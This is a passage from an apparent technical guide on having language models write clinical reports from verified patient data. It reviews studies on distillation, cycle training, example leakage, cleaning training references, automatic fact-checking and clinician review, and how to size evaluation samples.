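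In a hospital, if the teacher often writes "There is no pericardial effusion" when the record has no entry for it, the student would learn to do the same. Clinicians therefore need to review a sample of the teacher's reports before training starts. The method of multiplying records also needs to change. The example ultrasound record has five fields and would give 31 versions, but if the software deletes a field, the teacher's report will probably not mention it, and the student would learn to leave out missing values. Replacing the value with "not recorded" would let the student learn to report that it is missing.

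Distillation also reduced some types of error more than others. The student trained on the mixture averaged 0.05 uncheckable statements per text, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4.1 with a zero-shot prompt, but it contradicted the data 0.90 times per text, compared with 0.14. Most of those contradictions were in the weather forecasts, whose records are thousands of tokens long. Short clinical records should cause fewer, but the result is still a reason to have software insert the numbers when a distilled model writes the text.

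Finally, distillation does not adapt a model to local style. The student model will write the same generic prose as its teacher, though at lower cost and without sending patient data to an outside company.

### Learning from records and reports that do not match

Many hospitals have old reports in one archive and measurements in another, with no reliable way to link them. Cycle training can use both. It trains two models that do opposite jobs. The forward model, *F*, writes text from data, and the reverse model, *R*, extracts data from text. Training alternates between two exercises:

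- *R* converts an old report into a table, and *F* tries to rewrite the original report from that table. The difference between the two reports is used to improve *F*.
- *F* writes a report from a real record, and *R* tries to recover the record from it. The difference between the two records is used to improve *R*.

For a report *t* of *n* tokens, the first exercise minimizes

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log p(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁, *R*(*t*))

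The loss is small when *F* assigns a high probability to each token of the real report, given the tokens before it and the table that *R* extracted. Neither exercise needs a record and a report on the same patient.

*Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (Wang, Collins and colleagues, 2023) tested the method with T5, a small model with 220 million parameters, on four public collections of encyclopedia facts, restaurant data and Wikipedia tables. Some versions were first trained on 100 matched pairs. Two experts counted the errors in a sample of 204 texts. The figures below are errors per 100 input facts, averaged over the four collections.

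| Training | Contradicted facts | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 pairs | 8.1 | 14.8 | 21.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 pairs, then cycle training | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning on all available pairs | 2.1 | 11.5 | 8.5 |

Cycle training with 100 pairs produced fewer hallucinations than ordinary fine-tuning on all the pairs, even though the two largest collections had more than 33,000 pairs each. This may be because *R* extracts its table from the report itself. If a human writer added something that was not in the original record, *R* can include it in the table, so *F* does not learn to write it without support. The sample was small, though, with 17 texts per method and collection if the researchers divided it evenly.

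On encyclopedia facts, cycle training without any matched pairs still beat ordinary fine-tuning on 100 pairs by most measures. But on the smallest collection, which had 526 training examples, it did much worse, with a BLEU score of 4 compared with 23 for fine-tuning.

The data and the texts also have to be about similar things. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of texts that described the facts in the data from 0% to 100%, quality rose quickly up to about 50% and then leveled off. A hospital with thousands of old ultrasound reports on other patients might meet this condition, but a laboratory with a new measurement that nobody has described in prose would not.

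The researchers did not test cycle training on clinical text or with a large language model. Today's models can turn a report into a table fairly well without special training, so a hospital might now do better to have one extract records from its old reports, as Rouhizadeh and colleagues did, and train a model on the resulting pairs. The drawback, as in that study, is that the model would get no practice at leaving things out.

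### Examples in the prompt

A few matched pairs are enough for few-shot prompting. They show the model the department's format and wording without training, but the gains are often modest. In the bilingual study, three examples raised the average ROUGE-1 score by 0.04.

Examples don't necessarily make a report more faithful, either. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had GPT-4 explain hospital stays to 20 patients in plain language, based on a section of the doctors' notes. Two medical students in their sixth year labeled every statement that the notes did not support:

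| Prompt | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Five summaries as doctors wrote them | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Five summaries without unsupported statements | 0.40 | 0.97 |

The totals are 9, 14 and 8 hallucinations, so the differences could easily be due to chance. But nothing in the study suggests that examples reduce hallucination, and the doctors' original summaries may have increased it.

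### How an example leaks into a new report

The model continues from the whole prompt, which includes any example as well as the new patient's record. The instructions can identify the example as an example, but like any rule in a prompt, this doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the two separate. A phrase from the example therefore becomes more likely to appear in the new report, whether or not it is true of the new patient.

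*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a pilot study of 100 chest X-rays. For each one, software picked the three most similar-looking X-rays from a pool of 400 others and added their reports to the prompt. LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, then wrote a report on the new image. The researchers counted a finding as leaked if it appeared in the new report and in at least one of the three retrieved reports, but not in the radiologist's report on the patient.

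At least one finding leaked from the old reports supplied as examples into the model's report in 76% of cases. To see how often this would happen by coincidence, Idoko and colleagues compared reports the model had written without examples with the old reports it would have received, and found such an overlap in only 18%. When they deliberately supplied reports with different findings, the leakage rate rose to 98%.

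The model also copied whole phrases from the old reports. In 95% of cases, at least eight consecutive words in the new report appeared in one of the old reports but not in the radiologist's report. The copied phrases included a description of the position of another patient's catheter and a statement that the right breast was absent.

The old reports nevertheless doubled the F1 score for findings, from 0.20 to 0.40, so a hospital that looked only at this score would have judged the examples a clear success.

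Much of the problem came from the choice of examples. The software chose them by comparing images, and two chest X-rays can look much alike even if only one shows disease. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no abnormal findings, it picked at least one abnormal report as an example. Leaks were no less likely when the images were more similar.

In a simulation, Idoko and colleagues kept only the old reports whose findings overlapped enough with the new patient's. This cut the number of unsupported findings available for copying from 2.18 to 0.84 per X-ray, while the examples still covered 60% of the real findings. The simulation took the new patient's findings from the radiologist's report, which a system that is still interpreting the X-ray does not have. A system that writes from verified variables could choose examples by their findings instead of by the look of the image, because a qualified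 person has checked the new patient's findings before the writing starts.

The 76% rate probably overstates the danger for such a system. LLaVA-1.5 was poor at reading X-rays and left out findings in about three quarters of its reports, so the old reports were often the best source it had. A current model with a table of values has much less need to copy. The risk is greatest where the table has a gap. If the example report includes "There is no pericardial effusion" because the examiner looked and saw none, the model could easily copy that sentence into the report of a patient whose record has no entry for effusion.

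The choice of examples can reduce this risk. At least one should come from a record with missing fields, to show how the department reports missing data. If software inserts the values, the examples can contain field names such as `{ejection_fraction}` instead of numbers, so the model has no numbers to copy from them. Basing the examples on invented patients avoids exposing a real patient's details if the model does copy a phrase.

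### References that teach hallucination

With hundreds or thousands of reference reports, a hospital can fine-tune a model. But radiologists and other doctors write for colleagues and include whatever they know, even if it is not in the data the model will receive. Fine-tuning on their reports therefore also trains the model to write statements that its data does not support.

In *LLM-RG4*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is in MIMIC-CXR, one of the two large public collections of chest X-ray reports. They looked for content that nobody could infer from a single image, such as comparisons with earlier scans, past procedures or a note that the radiologist had phoned the ward. A classifier found such content in 88.5% of the test reports and in 55% to 92% of the reports generated by six earlier models.

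To clean the training reports, the researchers had Llama 3 rewrite them without the unsupported content. The classifier checked each rewrite and sent it back if unsupported content remained, up to three times. The researchers discarded any report whose diagnoses in the impression had changed. They kept comparisons with an earlier report when the model would also receive that report.

Only 1.5% of the reports by the model trained on the cleaned data contained such content. The model also has a new design, but the data seem to be the main cause of the low rate, because an older model, CXRMate, had a rate of 1.0% in a similar test after it was retrained on the cleaned reports.

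These rates cover only a few types of hallucination, so a report with an invented tumor could still pass. The same classifier helped clean the training data and measured the result, so any phrase it overlooks would be missing from both counts. Still, a fall from at least 55% to 1.5% is too large for this to explain. The fall also fits the experiment by Kang and colleagues, who roughly halved the share of findings with invented comparisons by adding the missing context to the input instead of removing the comparisons from the reports.

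Hegselmann and colleagues cleaned their references by hand. In 100 summaries written by doctors, two medical students found 286 statements that the selected notes did not support. Many were probably true, since the doctors knew the patients and the students saw only one section of the record. The researchers removed or replaced these statements, then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 once on the original summaries and once on the cleaned ones.

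Cleaning reduced Llama 2's hallucinations from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, but the number of missing key facts hardly changed (3.77 and 3.73). With only 20 summaries per version, the reduction in hallucinations is about one and a half standard errors if the two sets are treated as independent, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-4, without examples or training, had 0.45 hallucinations and 0.82 missing key facts per summary.

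Having a large number of references didn't help either. The researchers also trained an older model, LED, on 80,140 of the doctors' summaries. It had the highest ROUGE scores in the study because it imitated the doctors' wording best. But the students rated summaries from a version trained on about 21,000 examples well below GPT-4's on all five criteria, including consistency with the notes.

### What fine-tuning leaves unsolved

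Even a large set of reports in a standard format does not guarantee accurate output. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven small models to write the impression from the findings. They trained the models on 1,900 German reports on thrombectomy, in which doctors remove a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. Two radiologists then examined the output of the best four models for 100 other reports from the same set.

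The impression should include the TICI score, which grades how well the procedure restored blood flow. According to the paper, the findings already contained a score in 83 of the 100 test reports, so the models mostly had to copy it. They got it completely right in only 66% to 71% of these reports. In the rest, the score was missing, partly right or wrong.

The models had even more trouble with the number of attempts to remove the clot. Gemma 2 mentioned it in 56 reports but got it right in only 23, whereas Mistral mentioned it in 38 and got it right in 29. In one published example, all four models wrote that there had been no complications, although a bleed had occurred during the procedure. That statement is presumably common in the training reports, so this looks like the same error as the unsupported "no pericardial effusion".

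The study did not test the models without fine-tuning, so it can't show how much the 1,900 reports helped. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. A stronger model would probably copy a score more reliably. A system with verified variables would not need to rely on the model to copy them, because software could insert both the TICI score and the number of attempts.

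Templates can produce training reports without unsupported statements, but a model trained on those reports can still hallucinate. *Beyond Fluency* used a dataset of 218 patients with spine scans and a grade for each disc, but no reports. It generated reports from the grades with sentence templates and used most of them to fine-tune MedGemma. The fine-tuned model mentioned vertebrae that do not exist, although no template could have produced them. MedGemma was working from images, and a model that receives the grades would have less to infer. But a department that already has templates good enough to train a model may not need the model.

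### How many reports to commission

No study has measured how the quality of reports written from a clinical table improves with the number of expert-written references. The available results still suggest an order of priorities, because the first few references are useful for several purposes and later ones mostly for training.

| Use | Reports | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on conventions and supplying examples for the prompt | 5 to 10 | Enough to include a normal case, an abnormal one, a gap in the record and an uncertain finding |
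| Testing the choice of findings, the wording and the omissions | 50 to 100 | Enough to detect large differences between prompts or models |
| Fine-tuning | 100 or more, in addition to the test reports | The smallest number that worked in the studies above |

A new project should start with the first row, since nobody can write a consistent set of reports until the clinicians have agreed on conventions. Most of the remaining effort should go into the test reports. If the model leaves out an important finding in 20% of cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 50 test reports and about 8 with 100. That is precise enough to identify a bad prompt, but not to choose between two good ones. The test reports have to stay out of the prompt and any training data, or the model will score well on cases it has already seen.

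It is also worth having two clinicians write separate reports on perhaps 20 of the test cases. If they disagree about which findings to include in a quarter of those cases, a model that differs from one clinician just as often may not be making errors.

Fine-tuning makes sense only if the test shows a problem that better instructions, examples and a stronger model cannot solve, or if the hospital must run a small model on its own computers. In the second case, distillation from a large model may be the cheaper first step. The time experts need to write reports varies enormously. At the walking laboratory's rate, even ten reports would take 50 to 100 staff hours.

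Cleaning existing reports also takes time. The two medical students in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues each spent 30 hours labeling 100 summaries written by doctors and another 6 hours resolving their differences. Only about half of the statements they had marked independently were the same.

A project that commissions new reports can avoid most of this work by giving the clinicians only the verified record, without the images or the patient's history, so that they have little opportunity to add facts the model will not receive. If a cardiologist objects that a sensible report must include the patient's sex or the state of the aortic valve, the record needs another field. The department can then add the field before training, rather than train the model to invent the information.

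## Checking a report when there is no reference

Developers can check a report written from verified variables even if no clinician has written one on the same case. The record contains every fact about the patient that the model received, so developers can compare the report with it.

### Support and coverage

Two measures follow from this. Support is the share of the report's claims that rest on the record, and coverage is the share of the required fields that the report states correctly:

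support = supported claims / all claims in the report

coverage = required fields stated correctly / all required fields

They resemble the precision and recall of TBFact, except that TBFact compares a report with a radiologist's text. A field marked "not recorded" counts as stated if the report mentions the gap. For the example ultrasound record, with its five fields, three possible reports would score as follows:

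| Report | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "The ejection fraction is 38%." | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All five fields, plus "The aortic valve is normal" and "The atria are of normal size" | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| All five fields and nothing else | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

A developer who measured only support might choose the first report, which leaves out the enlarged ventricle and the leaking valve. Coverage alone would not distinguish the second report from the third, although the second contains two invented findings.

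The third report would still get perfect scores if the ejection fraction in the record were wrong, or if the report opened with the missing fields and mentioned the weak ventricle only in the last sentence. Someone would have to check the images to find the wrong value, and a clinician would have to judge whether the report is useful. Percentages also give every claim the same weight, so a report with 49 trivial correct claims and one dangerous made-up claim has 98% support. It therefore helps to list the unsupported claims as well as count them.

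Coverage depends on someone deciding which fields are required. With five fields, all of them are required. For the 185-field endometriosis form, clinicians would have to mark the fields that belong in every report and write rules for the others, such as "state the size of a nodule if there is one".

### Matching values by rule

The simplest check uses ordinary software. It extracts each number from the report, converts it to the unit used in the record and looks for the same value in the right field. It then looks for the words that stand for codes, such as "moderate" next to "regurgitation". Because the record also lists which data are missing, the software can search for stock phrases that would wrongly fill those gaps, such as "no pericardial effusion".

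These rules give the same result every time and catch errors such as "6.2 mm". They fail when the wording is unexpected. A programmer may have written a rule for "no pericardial effusion" but not for "the pericardium is unremarkable", and a rule that looks for "moderate" near "regurgitation" could pass a sentence in which "moderate" describes the ventricle. The rules also handle negation poorly, as in the breast MRI study.

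A language model can write the rule for checking a claim against a large record. *DOSSIER: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* describes a system that identifies the medical concepts in a claim and gives them to a model along with the layout of the database. The model writes a database query, and ordinary software runs it on the patient's data, so the model never receives the record. A physician who cannot read the query can still look at the rows it returns. But a faulty query could return the wrong rows, and the physician would have to notice that they do not answer the question.

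### Testing entailment in both directions

Models trained for natural language inference judge whether one short text entails another (van Deemter's ⊨). Such a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) uses a natural language inference model to check generated text without a reference. A simple template first turns each field into a sentence. To find omissions, the software takes the generated text as the premise and tests each fact separately as the hypothesis. To find hallucinations, it takes all the facts together as the premise and the whole text as the hypothesis. A test passes if the model rates entailment as more likely than either contradiction or neutral.

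In their example, the data list Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Test | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text entail that Blue Spice is a pub? | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| Does the text entail that it is in the riverside area? | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Passed |
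| Do the two facts entail the text? | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Hallucination |

Both verdicts are right, but the model labels the missing pub and the invented remark about children as contradictions, when the text just does not mention the pub and the data do not mention children. The pass or fail result is therefore more informative than the choice between "contradiction" and "neutral".

Dušek and Kasner compared the method with hand-written rules, using restaurant descriptions that experts had labeled. The table shows how often each method correctly classified a text as faultless or faulty.

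| Method | Output of an older text generator | Texts written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 99.5% | 88.5% |
| Entailment model | 97.8% | 70.0% |

Both tools did well on the generator's predictable sentences and much worse on human writing. Current language models vary their wording more than that generator did, so the right-hand column may be the better guide to how the tools would perform on reports written by these models. The entailment model was a small one from 2019, and a current language model would probably do better on the same test.

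Many of its false alarms came from reasonable paraphrases. It rejected "cheap" for a price below £20, and it might likewise reject "enlarged" for a ventricle of 62 mm unless the template also stated the normal limit. Templates also need careful wording where data are missing. "Pericardial effusion: none recorded" could lead the model to accept "There is no pericardial effusion". "Nobody recorded whether there is a pericardial effusion" is harder to misread.

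The hallucination test also gives one verdict on the whole text. If a 20-sentence report fails, the clinician cannot tell from the result which sentence to correct.

### Checking claim by claim

Splitting the report into single claims solves that problem. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that checks hospital summaries against a patient's notes in three steps:

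1. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, rewrites the summary as short statements that each make one claim.
2. For each claim, search software retrieves up to 50 related facts from the notes.
3. The language model compares the claim with these facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

"Not supported" covers contradictions and claims that are only partly right, such as "The left ventricle is moderately enlarged" when the record gives no grade. "Not addressed" means the notes do not mention the matter, as with the pericardial effusion.

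To test the system, 25 clinicians labeled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 hospital stays, with three clinicians for each statement. The majority label, or a further discussion where all three disagreed, became the standard. The study's abstract sets VeriFact's best agreement with this standard, 92.7%, against the clinicians' best agreement with each other, 88.5%, and suggests that the system exceeds the average clinician. But the first figure is for whole sentences and the second for single claims. These are the matching figures for summaries that a model had written:

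| Unit | VeriFact and the agreed label | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The advantage disappears for single claims. Even the matched comparison favors VeriFact, because only VeriFact was scored against an agreed label. The same is true of the models that Spaanderman and colleagues tested.

Overall agreement is also a generous measure, because most statements in these summaries were supported and therefore easy to label. Where at least one of the three clinicians had marked a claim "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time, close to the 33% expected if two clinicians always agreed and the third always disagreed with them. The clinicians' labels are therefore weakest as a standard for the claims that matter most. One of VeriFact's best configurations labelled no sentence in the model-written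 summaries "not addressed", the category for invented details.

Some errors arise when a model splits the report into single claims, before any claim is judged. One summary listed several examinations and then several conditions that they had ruled out. When the model split it, one of the resulting claims was that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye. The model can also leave claims out, and those are never judged. *FactEHR*, which built a dataset from 2,168 clinical notes, found large differences in how well models split text into facts, with Llama 3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini.

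Retrieval is the other weak point. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians far more often when it retrieved 50 facts than when it retrieved 5, because a judge cannot confirm a claim if the evidence for it is missing. A short verified record needs no retrieval, since all of it fits in the prompt.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact does not look for omissions and treats everything in the notes as true. A developer can check for omissions by testing whether the report states each required field. These checks should run before the clinician edits the draft, because clinicians add things they know from the patient. The researchers warn that agreement on single claims could then fall from 88.8% toward 79.2%, the figure for summaries written by physicians.

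### Model judges and their blind spots

A model judge can also read the whole report at once. It receives the record, the report and a list of error types, and must quote each faulty sentence, name the error and identify the relevant field in the record. This lets a person check each finding, which a score from 1 to 5 alone would not.

The best recent test of such a judge is *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), from the Charité hospital in Berlin. Six language models read invented patient files and entered statements into a simulated hospital system, for example for a meeting about a cancer patient. About half of the 91 test cases included a document with a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Each model handled every case under three conditions, making 1,638 runs in total.

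| Checks before each entry | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Only basic system checks | 19.4% |
| Eleven fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Rules and a model judge | 13.2% |

The rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. The judge looked for overstated certainty, wrong negation, wrong timing, contradictions and omissions. The rules and the judge together prevented about a third of the serious errors, although the effect of the rules alone could be due to chance.

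The rules and the judge blocked 595 entries, but 404 of these (68%) were correct. These false alarms did no measurable harm in the simulation, because the models could revise and resubmit their entries, but in a hospital some of them would take up a clinician's time. A serious error also remained in 24% of the runs in which the software blocked at least one incorrect entry, in some cases because the model removed only the part that the software had flagged.

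Eminovic and colleagues then replaced the 31-billion-parameter judge with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the six models, but errors did not fall further. They conclude that the remaining errors came from misleading statements that looked well supported, not from a weak judge. Verifying the data before writing the report addresses this cause directly, because a qualified person has already confirmed facts such as which lung collapsed.

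A judge can also miss the same errors that the writer makes. If "There is no pericardial effusion" is a likely sentence for the model that wrote it, it will be just as likely for a copy of that model acting as judge. VeriFact used the same model to write and judge the summaries, and Eminovic and colleagues cite earlier evidence that model judges favor their own output. Using a judge from another company reduces the risk but does not remove it, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Sanlier and colleagues found for data extraction.

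For these reasons, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* asks researchers to name the judge's version, publish its prompt and report how well it agrees with people. A hospital without reference reports can measure this by taking reports that clinicians have found faultless, changing one statement in each to make it wrong, and counting how many of these errors the judge finds.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese emergency reports in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. In 100 reports with 64 planted errors, DeepSeek-R1 found 60.9% of the errors with a zero-shot prompt and 84.4% when the prompt included six example reports, five of them with marked errors. Such examples take much less work to prepare than reference reports, because a department can make them from a template.

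The researchers then ran the model on 800 real reports that nobody had reviewed yet. It flagged about 207 errors, and senior radiologists confirmed 117 of them (56.5%). The planted errors allow a rough estimate of how many it missed:

real errors ≈ confirmed flags / share of errors the judge finds

Dividing 117 by 0.844 gives about 139 errors, so the judge would have missed about 22. The true number is probably higher, because planted errors such as a swapped side tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones.

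### What experts should rate

Experts can judge qualities that the automatic methods cannot, such as whether the order of the findings makes sense or whether a colleague could act on the report. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* requires at least two independent experts for each review and a description of how they were kept from knowing who or what wrote each text.

Human raters also make mistakes. When Dušek and Kasner reexamined 100 encyclopedia texts on which their method and human raters disagreed, the method was right about 42. The raters tended to give accurate texts lower marks for accuracy if the grammar was poor. With language models, the risk is that raters will give inaccurate texts high marks for accuracy because they are well written. It helps to have the experts mark errors against the record first, then rate usefulness separately.

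### How many reports to check

Suppose that reviewers check *n* reports and find no hallucinations. If the true share of reports with a hallucination is *p*, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

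| Reports checked, all clean | Upper limit of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A hospital therefore needs about 300 clean reports before it can claim a rate below 1%. If it finds one hallucination, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and it needs about 470 reports to make the same claim.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers find every hallucination. If they find only a share *s* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). Reviewers who miss half would have to find no hallucinations in 600 reports, instead of 300, to reach the same limit.

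It also assumes that the sample resembles the patients the hospital will use the system for. If one record in ten has no entry for pericardial effusion, a random sample of 300 includes only about 30 such records. Even if all 30 reports contain no hallucinations, the model could still be writing "There is no pericardial effusion" for up to 10% of the patients with no entry. Checking extra records with missing fields makes sense because hallucination is most likely there. Reports that the developers used to improve the prompt do not count toward the total, and the count restarts when the model changes.

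### How clinicians receive generated reports

In practice, the last check is the clinician who signs the report. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies, most of them on reports generated from images. They rated the risk of bias as high in 72 studies, serious in 14, and low in none. Only 15 studies examined clinicians working with a model's draft. Studies also rarely accounted for cases in which the model produced no usable report, which makes the published results look better than they should.

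The largest comparison in the review is a study of chest X-rays, in which readers rated reports by a model and by radiologists:

| | Model's reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Missed a finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Included a false finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |

Each percentage comes from 8,580 ratings, but several readers rated the same cases, so the effective sample is smaller. The model was slightly worse on every measure. In another chest X-ray study, half or more of the raters found the model's report at least as good as the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another. Both the model's and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors, so raters' acceptance of a report is not evidence that it is safe.

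The effect on working time depends on the task. With a model's help, radiologists read brain MRI scans in 53 seconds instead of 61. In a study of impressions, radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing a model's draft and 12.2 seconds editing a radiologist's. They also changed about twice as many words in the model's draft. Huang and colleagues did not combine results across studies because the tasks and definitions differed too much. They also excluded preprints, so the newest systems are probably underrepresented.

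### How many errors reviewers catch

Planted errors can test people as well as models. In the study by Shen and colleagues, radiologists checked the same 100 reports as DeepSeek-R1. Residents found only 51.6% and 53.1% of the planted errors, while attending and senior radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%. A tired clinician signing a long list of mostly correct reports might well find fewer, because half of the study's reports contained an error and the readers' only task was to find them.

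Those readers were proofreading text. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to normal reporting. Three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard template or from a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors inserted by GPT-4. With the drafts, the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 with the template.

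The difference in errors could easily be due to chance. The researchers take the result as a sign that reports stay accurate despite errors in the drafts, but only about 15 of the signed reports started from a faulty draft. They also do not report what share of the planted errors the readers removed. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false. The highlighting would draw attention to an invented nodule but not to a real one that the draft left out.

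Two studies of hospital notes instead followed errors that occurred naturally. In an audit of 50 emergency-department drafts, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented statement, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with the draft deleted the statement, and the least experienced one left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but when the physicians wrote notes on the same patients by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time.

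*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* had residents edit summaries written by physicians and by a model. The residents made over 20% fewer edits to the model's summaries, yet senior physicians judged that these contained somewhat more invented or distorted content after editing. Most of it was minor, such as events in the wrong order. The pattern fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, which also affected the radiologists who received wrong mammogram categories. Fewer edits can therefore mean that the draft was better or that the reader checked it less carefully.

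Many edits do not correct errors. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians correct details such as names and doses, but they also turn paragraphs into lists and move text between sections. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians catch errors has to count the errors before and after editing. The authorship test in Geneva cannot replace that count, because its experts were not looking for errors.

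### Checking the inputs or the finished text

A system that writes from verified variables needs two checks, because neither replaces the other:

| | Checking the inputs | Checking the finished text |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Images, measurements and notes | The verified record |
| Finds | Wrong and missing values | Hallucinations, omissions and wrongly merged facts |
| Misses | Anything the model adds or leaves out later | Values that are wrong in the record |
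| Who can do it | Someone able to interpret the source | Anyone who understands the terms, with help from software |

Two checks should still take less time than checking the finished text directly against the patient's notes. The clinicians in the VeriFact study, who checked text this way, spent 1,618 hours on about 39,900 judgments, or nearly two and a half minutes each, because they had to search the whole record for evidence. At that rate, checking a report with 20 claims would take almost 50 minutes, compared with about five for 20 fields at the pace of the Dutch cancer registry. The comparison is rough, since the VeriFact clinicians saw each statement out of context and the registry's physician knew which items to look for. But clinicians don't have 50 minutes for each report, and one who has to search the notes will in practice check only a few of its claims.

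With a verified record, the second check is to compare the text with a short table. Software can confirm the numbers and mark every sentence it cannot link to a field. In a report on the example record, it would mark "There is no pericardial effusion." Eminovic and colleagues similarly recommend directing human review to the statements that automatic checks cannot verify. The clinician still has to read the rest, because a sentence with the right number can be wrong in other ways and a missing finding leaves no sentence to mark. The software should also list any required fields it cannot find in the text.
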